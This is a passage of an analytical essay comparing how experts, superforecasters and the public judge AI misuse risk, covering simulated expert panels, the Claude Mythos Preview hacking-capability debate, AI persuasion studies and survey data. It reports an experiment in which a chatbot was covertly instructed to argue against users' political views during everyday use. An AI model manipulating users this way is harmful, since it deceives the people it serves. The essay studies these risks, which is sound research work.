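Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group without AI most likely makes 20 attempts a year but could make anywhere from 10 to 160. The mean is about 42. A simulated expert says AI raises the most likely number to 25, with a range of 15 to 45. The mean falls to about 27, even though the expert thinks AI makes attacks more frequent.

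Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated both cyber studies with simulated panels based on different models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz had also worked on the ransomware study.) They first asked the panels to predict how well various AI systems had done on security tests whose results were already known. The average error was about 4 to 6 percentage points, but the plausible range given by a simulated expert contained the true result only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

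On the workshop's questions, the two human groups were 16.6 percentage points apart on average. GPT-5.1's panel was 5.0 points from Group A, while Opus 4.1's was 12.8 points away and gave higher estimates. This doesn't show that Group A is right, because both models might give too much weight to success on exercises, as Group B would argue.

The repeat of the ransomware study suggests that the low quantities came partly from the choice of model. GPT-5.1 stayed close to the human medians for the number of attackers and attempts, while Opus 4.1 went above them when the AI was very capable. The wording also affected the estimates. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom, and that the ransom is about $550,000 when they do. The question was about the ransom from victims who pay, but most simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified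 this, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median.

In another comparison, reported in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five AI models gave lower average risk ratings than senior and specialist security professionals across 18 questions. The paper calls this systematic underestimation, which assumes the professionals' ratings were accurate. Comparing their ratings with the models' can't show whether they were.

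Simulated panels are also a poor way to study differences between professions, because five characters played by one model are closer to one opinion than to five. In the ransomware study, changing the character a model played shifted its first answers by 2.4 percentage points on average, while changing the model shifted them by 4.8. After the simulated experts exchanged views, the difference between characters fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

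Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the security experts in the workshop's questions with five simulated superforecasters. This changed the averages by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Real security experts and real superforecasters might differ by much more, or for reasons the models don't reproduce.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, security professionals had to judge an actual model rather than a hypothetical one. Anthropic considered the model so capable at hacking that it limited access to selected organisations, which could use the model to secure their own software.

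The sceptics included the lead maintainer of curl, a widely scrutinised software library. Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and he saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. The startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted someone who said the announcement "smells overhyped". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had released a video about the model's dangers, gave even odds that its abilities had been exaggerated.

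Others were impressed. The browser maker Mozilla rated Mythos Preview on par with elite security researchers, and Amazon's cloud business found it better than previous models. The security company Palo Alto Networks said Mythos and other leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that policymakers should treat the model as a national security risk.

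Practitioners took both sides, and their statements don't show what most security professionals thought. The companies that praised the model had early access through a programme that offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which may have made their assessments more favourable. The curl maintainer was working with code that other AI tools had already searched, so Mythos may have found little there either because it was no better than those tools or because few flaws were left.

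Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, distinguishes finding flaws in software from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two abilities that the dispute had treated as one. About fifteen sets of tests of the second ability put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

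The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain probably came more from fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. The curl maintainer could therefore be right about searching for flaws while Anthropic was right about exploiting them.

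Some of the disagreement came from confusion about versions. An early internal version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better. People who saw little difference between the two models were sometimes looking at results for the early version. Others relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum, which can't show a large difference in ability.

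The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, called Claude Mythos Preview "a step up" from earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not say at that stage whether the model was able to attack well-defended systems. Epoch AI's review includes another AISI result, in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts. Every other model tested had failed all ten.

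Mythos Preview has also essentially mastered Cybench, according to Epoch AI. The workshop estimated that criminals with unrestricted access to a model at that level would have a 40–65% chance of success, and that estimate now applies to an existing model. The test scores don't settle the disagreement between Group A and Group B, which was about what such scores would mean.

### Is AI persuasion overrated?

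Some misinformation researchers think people worry too much about AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 paper by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who called fears about generative AI and misinformation "overblown" in its title. By September 2026, Simon had described AI as "a worryingly-good persuader" in the title of an article, but added there that it was not yet time to panic.

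These are the views of a few researchers, not a survey of their field. Comparing them with a poll about public worries would not measure a gap between experts and the public, because the researchers and the poll respondents would be answering different questions. Some experts are worried too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers and AI developers who have warned that highly persuasive AI could be very disruptive.

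Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive AI is when people agree to talk to it. In text conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes, AI models and several kinds of human persuaders tried to change people's minds about UK policy issues. The table shows how far people moved on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
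|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for AI.

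AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very bad at telling when a partner was making things up. This means that someone spreading disinformation loses little persuasive power by ignoring the truth.

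AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. People could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

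This is strong evidence that AI can persuade people, but much weaker evidence about elections, because voters are rarely paid to discuss policy with a chatbot for 15 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore studied a chatbot that people used for everyday purposes.

They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some had a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary version. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds on the same policy.

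Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points.

The covert version mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people using it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. This rarity explains only part of the difference, because a passing remark of about 50 words also persuades less than a whole discussion. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive a covert argument was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

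People given the covert version were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might change more minds, but it would also risk losing customers and being caught.

These results support the sceptics about one route to influence, in which a company secretly instructs its chatbot to slip an argument into ordinary conversations. They don't cover a political campaign that contacts voters and raises the subject itself. Such a campaign still has to get people to reply. If one voter in twenty had a conversation as effective as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the average shift across all voters would be 12.9 × 0.05, or about 0.6 points, immediately afterwards and about 0.1 points several months later. These figures are only a rough guide because the study measured opinions on policies rather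 than votes. They still show that timing and reach could matter more to a close election than further gains in persuasiveness.

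## Do AI experts worry less about misuse than the public?

AI experts are not consistently less worried about misuse than the public, though they are far more optimistic about AI. The two groups differ less on questions about deliberate harm than on questions about AI in general, and experts are sometimes more worried. Most surveys that compare them measure attitudes rather than forecasts, so nobody can score the answers for accuracy.

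### The American surveys

The largest direct comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the US, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Some conferences were about business, policy or ethics, so the experts probably included people who have never built an AI system. Pew weighted the public's answers to match the population. It couldn't do the same for the experts because nobody has reliable figures on who works in AI, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

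| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| *Extremely or very concerned about:* | | |
| AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
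| AI being used to impersonate people | About two thirds | Higher than experts |
| Misuse of personal data | About 60% | Higher than experts |

General concern about AI is 36 percentage points higher among the public than among AI experts, but concern about inaccurate information is four points higher among the experts. Many people who are excited about AI must therefore also be very concerned about some of its effects.

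Of the three items, impersonation is the closest to misuse because people do it on purpose. The public was more worried about it than the experts were. The other two items are less clear. "Misuse of personal data" could mean a thief stealing records or a company using them in ways its customers never agreed to. "Inaccurate information" covers both deliberate lies and a chatbot's ordinary errors, which AI experts may know more about than most people.

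None of the concerns Pew listed was about cyberattacks or weapons. Eileen Yam of Pew said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that her team tries to keep questions at a "broad attitudinal level" and avoids jargon that would confuse respondents. This lets Pew ask everyone the same questions, but the answers are little help in judging how people view the kinds of attack that hazard thresholds usually cover.

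Critics of older research on experts and the public pointed out that a mostly male group of experts can make the effect of expertise look larger than it is. Pew Research Center breaks down its results on general optimism by sex, which allows a check. Among men, 53% of experts and 15% of the public were more excited than concerned, compared with 30% and 7% among women. The gap is smaller among women but still large, so the difference in sex ratio can't explain it. Female experts were far more worried than male experts about data misuse and inaccurate information, but about equally worried about impersonation.

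In another survey a year later, Pew Research Center (2025) found that Americans were still much more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

### Seventy-one scenarios in Germany

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, about the future of AI, including its use by criminals. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71 things AI might do or become within ten years.

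Respondents used six-point scales to judge how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to scores from −100 to +100. A likelihood score of 25 therefore means that the average answer was somewhat on the "likely" side of the middle, not that respondents gave the scenario a 25% probability.

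On average across all the scenarios, experts rated likelihood (25.2 against 12.7) and benefit (15.3 against −5.2) higher than the public did, and risk lower (19.3 against 34.7). The table shows some of these scenarios.

| By ten years from now, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
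| determines warfare | 39.8 | 23.8 | 72.0 | 66.4 |
| controls what messages we receive | 65.0 | 51.9 | 65.0 | 56.4 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 70.8 | 55.2 | 61.5 | 45.8 |
| drives cars independently | 60.2 | 68.9 | −11.1 | 36.1 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |

Only the first scenario is clearly about misuse. The next three could involve it, depending on who uses the AI and why. The experts rated all four as more likely and riskier than the public did, although their average risk score across all scenarios was lower. Much of that lower average comes from scenarios such as self-driving cars, which the experts, unlike the public, saw as fairly safe.

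Each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, so an average scenario had only about 25 expert ratings. The nine-point difference between experts and the public in the rated risk of criminal misuse could therefore be due to chance, though the 23-point difference in its rated likelihood is harder to explain that way. Experts also gave higher scores than the public to what they thought likely and lower scores to what they thought unlikely, so some of their extra concern about criminals may only reflect a greater willingness to choose extreme answers.

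The rankings don't have that problem. Both groups gave criminal misuse the highest risk score of all 71 scenarios and the worst overall score. If the AI experts worried less about misuse than the public, the difference should have appeared here.

The word "risk" is as ambiguous here as in the older hazard surveys. Asking about personal risk could also lower the score for an attack that would kill thousands of people but probably not the respondent. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society, but dropped that question because the answers were so similar to those about personal risk.

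The researchers also estimated how much each group's overall opinion of AI depended on the risks and benefits they saw. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks for the experts, but only twice as much for the public. Under these estimates, if a new use of AI raised someone's risk score by 10 points and their benefit score by 5, an expert's overall opinion would improve by about one point, while a member of the public's would hardly change. So people can agree about how dangerous a use of AI is and still disagree about whether the danger is worth accepting.

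### What researchers say when nobody gives them a list

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The answers can show whether misuse is what researchers worry about most, which a fixed list of scenarios can't. The team, at University College London, emailed almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 completed surveys from the summer of 2024. The respondents worked in 92 countries, with only 11% in the UK, and 77% were at universities or research organisations.

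The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%.

"Misuse" in this list means incorrect or inappropriate use, which need not be deliberate. But the team's example of it is a respondent who feared AI could be "misused in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that few respondents who mentioned misuse described a particular use, so it was often unclear whether they had an attacker in mind. If all of them did, and nobody's answer fell into both categories, the share most worried about deliberate harm would be about 20%, not counting small categories such as fraud and manipulation.

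An open question shows which worries come to mind without prompting. It turned up some that a survey designer might not have listed, such as hype (5.1%) and the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%). But it can't show how likely or serious people think a danger is. A researcher who thinks AI-assisted fraud is certain and human extinction has a 5% chance could reasonably name either one. The 3.4% and 10.6% are therefore the shares of researchers who put extinction and malicious use first, respectively, not the shares who take those dangers seriously.

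The low figure for existential risk is also less striking because answers were spread across so many categories that even the most common worry attracted only about one in ten. A further 4% of answers were about keeping AI under human control or in line with human values, which overlaps with the fear of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues treat the result as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. It shows that most researchers think of other dangers first, but the number of people who name a danger first is a poor measure of how much effort it deserves.

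Researchers and the British public chose the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Two of these are forms of misuse, although some researchers who study misinformation think the fear of AI's effect on it is overblown. The public's answers come from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, which used the same list. Only the researchers were asked the open question, so it can't be used to compare the groups. The comparison is rough because the researchers were sampled worldwide, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no large differences between their British respondents and the rest.

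The researchers and the public disagreed much more about AI's benefits than about its risks. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Of the researchers, 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Researchers can therefore judge AI more favourably than the public does while seeing the same dangers.

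O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard that supports this explanation. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public.

### Specialists in AI risk

People who study the dangers of AI for a living give much more alarming answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 of them in late 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists academics, staff of government AI safety institutes and risk managers at large companies among them.

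Participants considered 24 risks but estimated severity only for those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

The average probability of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, which formed a single category, was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). It fell to 12% on the assumption that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The average for false information was 12.8% without such efforts, but that category covered only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently. Another category combined deliberate disinformation campaigns with surveillance and censorship.

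Participants didn't always follow those definitions. One justified a severe rating for inadvertent false information partly by citing the cost of scams, which were a separate category.

All participants, whatever their speciality, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and the category that included disinformation (22.1%). As in the survey of AI researchers, misuse ranked first but fell short of a majority.

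A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, roughly 15 times the 0.3% that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave for a large human-caused epidemic. Much of this difference comes from the Delphi study's broader question, under which financial losses alone could qualify as a catastrophe. A computer worm ten times as costly as NotPetya would count even if it killed nobody. The comparison is also between a mean (21%) and a median (0.3%).

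Saeri and colleagues give reasons to treat their numbers with caution. Their participants specialise in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, so they may be less well calibrated than forecasters. Some volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may be more concerned about AI risk than other experts. Participants also rated the risks they specialise in, which may be the ones that worry them most.

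The full set of estimates gives another reason for doubt. The specialists put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because the risks are probably correlated and they never asked about the combined chance. Correlation would lower the figure, perhaps by a lot. But a specialist who gives 10% to one risk doesn't have to consider the other 17 groups' estimates, and nobody checked whether the total was believable. Specialists in environmental harm gave a 12% chance that AI would cause an environmental catastrophe by 2030 even with practical safeguards, the same figure as for weapons and cyberattacks.

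The ranking is more useful than the probabilities. The team found that the estimates for weapons and cyberattacks were among the highest whether or not they assumed new safeguards. The same category also came first when people were asked about their top concerns, a question that didn't depend on their speciality.

### Which AI experts?

Each of these studies used a different definition of "AI expert". The experts were conference speakers in the American survey, academics in the German one, people who had written AI papers in the London one, and specialists in AI risk in the Delphi study. Of the 119 German academics, 62 described themselves as "well-informed" or as having basic knowledge, rather than as experts or recognised authorities.

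AI experts' views also vary with their employer, as toxicologists' did. Pew Research Center found that 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. In the London survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Yet Karanam reports that the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in universities and industry. Working for a company may affect experts' trust in companies more than it affects which dangers worry them most.

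The people who build the most advanced models are nearly absent from these results. Only nine participants in the Delphi study said they worked for a leading AI company. The American and London surveys include people from industry, but that category covers anyone from a bank's data scientist to an engineer at OpenAI. The surveys therefore can't show whether developers who work with unreleased models worry more or less about misuse than the public.

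Whether surveyed experts worry less about misuse than the public depends on the question. American experts were less worried than the public about impersonation, while German academics thought criminal misuse more likely than the public did. The risk specialists sound the most alarmed, but no one asked the public to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030. People often give high probabilities for events they have rarely thought about, so the public's estimate might have been even higher.

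## Why do the groups disagree?

Two of the gaps between groups are large enough to need explaining. Virologists overestimated novices' chances of success in the laboratory by far more than superforecasters did. In the 2022 tournament, biorisk experts put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen a hundred times higher than superforecasters did. These gaps may have different causes, because predicting what novices can do is a different task from predicting an unprecedented disaster.

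The usual explanations don't all push estimates of risk in the same direction.

| Explanation | Whom it affects most | Effect on their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how often skilled work fails | Practitioners | Down |
| Forgetting how hard the skill was to learn | Practitioners | Up |
| Constant exposure to threats | Threat specialists | Mostly up |
| Worried people choosing the field, or the survey | Threat specialists | Up |
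| Professional or financial interest | Anyone with a stake | Either way |
| Access to restricted information | Threat specialists in or near government | Either way |
| Starting from past frequencies | Superforecasters | Down, if the event has never happened |
| Starting from a causal story | Specialists of all kinds | Usually up |

### Do practitioners overrate beginners?

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't fully write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that past weapons programmes needed this kind of skill as well as materials and written instructions. Virologists have seen experienced colleagues' experiments fail for reasons nobody could identify. If practitioners draw on that experience, they should be the hardest people to convince that a novice could succeed.

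Research on the "curse of expertise" suggests the opposite. In an experiment Pamela Hinds published in 1999, as described by the training company OpenSesame, people estimated how long a beginner would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail. The more expert they were, the more they underestimated the time. Tullis and Feder (2023) similarly found that learning a fact made people worse at judging whether novices would know it, because they had few clues about what other people knew. They also cite research in which warning people about the bias did not reduce it.

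The virologists' forecasts fit the curse of expertise much better. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, but 6.6% did. The biosecurity experts, many of whom probably had less bench experience, were closer.

Economists have a simple formula for the bias, which can be adapted to the trial:

forecast for novices = w × expert's own success rate + (1 − w) × novices' true success rate

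If w is 0, the expert judges novices' skill accurately, and if w is 1, the expert assumes that everyone is as skilled as the expert. Suppose a virologist would complete the three tasks in eight weeks 90% of the time (an invented figure). A w of only about 0.28 would then produce a forecast of 30%, since 0.28 × 90 + 0.72 × 6.6 is about 30. A fairly mild bias could therefore lead to a forecast more than four times the novices' actual success rate of 6.6%.

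Ouagrham-Gormley may still be right about tacit knowledge itself. Very few novices succeeded, although they had the materials and the internet, and the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks also supports this view. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares knowledge tests to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't show how well someone drives. But people with tacit knowledge don't necessarily allow for it when they judge others, because a skill that someone uses without thinking is easy to leave out of a forecast.

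But the curse of expertise can't explain all the errors. Superforecasters, most of whom presumably had no laboratory skills to project onto novices, expected three times as many successes with AI as there were. They may have been relying on AI's test scores. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial's designers also overestimated success in both groups, but they underestimated how well novices would grow cells, which is the opposite of the error this bias would cause.

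The virologists' high numbers could also have other explanations. They may have been thinking of students in their own laboratories, who have supervisors and have chosen to be there. Or they may have had less practice than superforecasters at giving small probabilities. I think the curse of expertise is the best-supported explanation of this gap, but the evidence is one trial and 17 virologists.

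How accurately people judged the novices explains little of their disagreement about catastrophe. Parry and colleagues asked whether people who judged the novices correctly also saw outbreak risk differently, partly because experts disagree so much about tacit knowledge. The most accurate forecasters were only slightly less worried than the whole sample, and opinions within each group varied far more than the groups differed from each other.

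### Who chooses to study threats?

People who already fear pandemics are more likely to make a career of preventing them and to answer a survey about them. This selection would raise threat specialists' estimates even if they learned nothing from their work about the size of the risk. The 2022 tournament shows clear signs of this selection. According to the organisers' report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

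If selection matters, the gap should shrink when researchers recruit from a different pool. The gap was smaller in the 2025 study of AI and epidemics, but that study also asked about a much smaller disaster. Selection is still the best-supported explanation for the tournament's gap on extinction.

Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on short-run questions, which were open for an average of 214 days in one large forecasting competition. Predicting little change often works well over a few months, but it could lead to estimates that are too low for a new technology over several decades. It seems to have led to estimates that were too low for AI test scores in the tournament.

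The effect of exposure to threats is harder to assess. People tend to think events are likelier when they can easily think of examples, and someone who reads every day about past attacks and possible new ones has many to draw on. This would raise threat specialists' estimates of every risk. Yet the tournament's experts expected fewer bioweapon attacks with more than 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did. Cybersecurity professionals deal with attacks constantly, but in the survey on computer worms they roughly agreed with superforecasters about the total damage.

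Exposure might also lower some estimates. Someone who has handled dangerous viruses safely for twenty years may come to feel that accidents won't happen to them. Exposure is a plausible explanation but has little direct support. None of these studies followed specialists from the start of their careers, so they can't show whether specialists became worried through their work or were already worried when they chose it.

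### Money, reputation and secrets

Toxicologists' judgments about chemicals were linked to who employed them, and the same is probably at least partly true of judgments about AI. A biosecurity researcher may find it easier to raise money when officials are frightened. A virologist may resist an estimate that could lead to restrictions on her research. An AI company has reasons to favor either a high or a low estimate of misuse risk, since a high one makes its product look capable and a low one makes regulation seem less urgent.

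Self-interest can explain almost any answer after the fact. To test that explanation, researchers would have to state in advance which way each person's interests should push the estimate, and the forecasting studies covered here did not do this. Self-interest is also not needed to explain the laboratory forecasts, since the virologists had no obvious financial reason to overstate how many undergraduates would complete three tasks.

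Some specialists may know things they can't share, such as details of a foiled plot or a suspected weapons programme. If so, they could be right to disagree with outsiders but unable to persuade them. The tournament's organisers kept the worst biological outcomes out of the debates for a similar reason, so forecasters couldn't exchange reasons on the questions where they disagreed most.

But disagreement can last without secrecy, since forecasters who could openly debate extinction from AI still disagreed about it. Secret information could also lower an estimate. A specialist who has read about a dozen plots that failed for simple reasons might worry less than someone who knows only that the plots existed.

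Specialists and forecasters may also be answering different questions without noticing. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. One side definitely has a star, and three others might. A person asked how confident they are of rolling a star could reasonably answer 1/6, counting only the side they know has one. If asked how plausible a star is, they might answer 4/6, because three more sides could have one. A threat specialist's job is often to find out what could happen so that it can be prevented. If they approach a survey question about how likely an attack is in the same way, their figure will be too high, even if they are right about every weakness they have found.

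### Base rates and causal stories

A forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, or from a causal story about how this particular event would come about. In the tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates were much closer for natural pandemics, which have a long record, than for extinction from engineered pathogens, which has none. Selection would produce much the same pattern, so the tournament alone can't show how much the choice of method matters.

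Without a record to go on, people are easily swayed by how a question is asked. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public and found that the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when they changed the wording and the examples. A shift this large means the public has no stable estimate of the risk.

The most detailed evidence on method comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which covered AI risk in general, including both misuse and the danger of AI acting on its own. The project brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe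 by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The organisers chose participants for their views. The sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and the organisers expected the worried group to be above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the worried participants. The project can therefore show how people with opposite views reason, but the gap between its two groups does not measure how much experts in general disagree. The worried group's starting median was 250 times the sceptics', whereas in the tournament the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

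The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and thought that a long chain of things would have to go wrong before everyone died. The worried group thought base rates were little help with something as new as advanced AI. When they did make a historical comparison, it was often to the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large mammals. One of them described the difference as "default-success" against "default-failure" reasoning.

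Invented numbers show how much that choice can matter. If extinction requires five separate failures, each with a 50% chance, the risk is

0.5^5 ≈ 3%

If survival requires five separate successes, each with an 80% chance, the risk is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Neither set of numbers looks extreme at any single step. The result depends on which outcome the forecaster treats as needing a chain of special conditions. The formula also assumes the steps are independent, but in practice one failure could cause several others.

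Causal stories don't always raise an estimate. The sceptics also had a causal story, but the chain of events in it could stop at many points. In the debate over biological weapons, someone who lists every stage of an attack may end up less worried than someone who only pictures the result.

The two sides disagreed much less about misuse than about AI acting on its own. The table shows their median forecasts for 2100.

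| Outcome by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in human well-being | 2% | 4% |

The worried group's estimate of the risk that AI would deliberately cause extinction was 600 times the sceptics'. Their estimate for extinction through misuse was about 17 times the sceptics', and the sceptics gave the higher estimate for a large fall in well-being. This pattern makes sense if the groups mainly disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals of its own. Someone who doubts that it would can still believe that some people will use a powerful tool to do harm.

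Some of the disagreement was also about timing. The worried group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or a large fall in well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. The worried group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. Someone who reads only the forecasts for 2100 could therefore miss the risk that the sceptics see later.

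The idea that the groups disagree about AI and extinction because they use different methods is fairly well supported, since participants on both sides described this difference themselves. For biology it is no more than plausible, because the tournament's debates left out the questions that divided people most. It also doesn't explain why people prefer one method to the other. A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that personality might be a cause, though nobody tested this. The sceptics may have been more conscientious, since they spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, and early readers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences.

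### Does shared evidence close the gap?

If people disagree because they have seen different evidence, showing everyone the same evidence should bring their views closer together. The laboratory trial offered a test of this, because Parry and colleagues repeated their survey after it. The median estimated chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 39 of the 65 people who answered again kept or raised their estimates.

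The range of answers may have narrowed partly because respondents imitated one another, since they had also seen each other's forecasts. A person who learns that their estimate is a hundred times the median has a reason to change it whatever the trial found. Parry and colleagues report the narrowing only for the whole sample, so we can't tell from it whether virologists moved towards superforecasters. Even the most accurate forecasters, who had the least to learn from the result, cut their median from 0.18% to 0.10%.

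Forecasters may have had good reasons to change their median so little. The trial tested models from mid-2025, while the question was about 2028 and included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. Forecasters also believed that novices' success was only loosely connected to outbreaks. When they imagined a trial in which 50% of novices succeeded rather than 5%, their median outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%. They cut their forecasts much more on whether novices could complete a full procedure for producing a virus, the question closest to what the trial had measured.

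People can therefore agree on a question after seeing evidence about it and still disagree about how large the danger is, because they also disagree about the other steps that would lead to harm.

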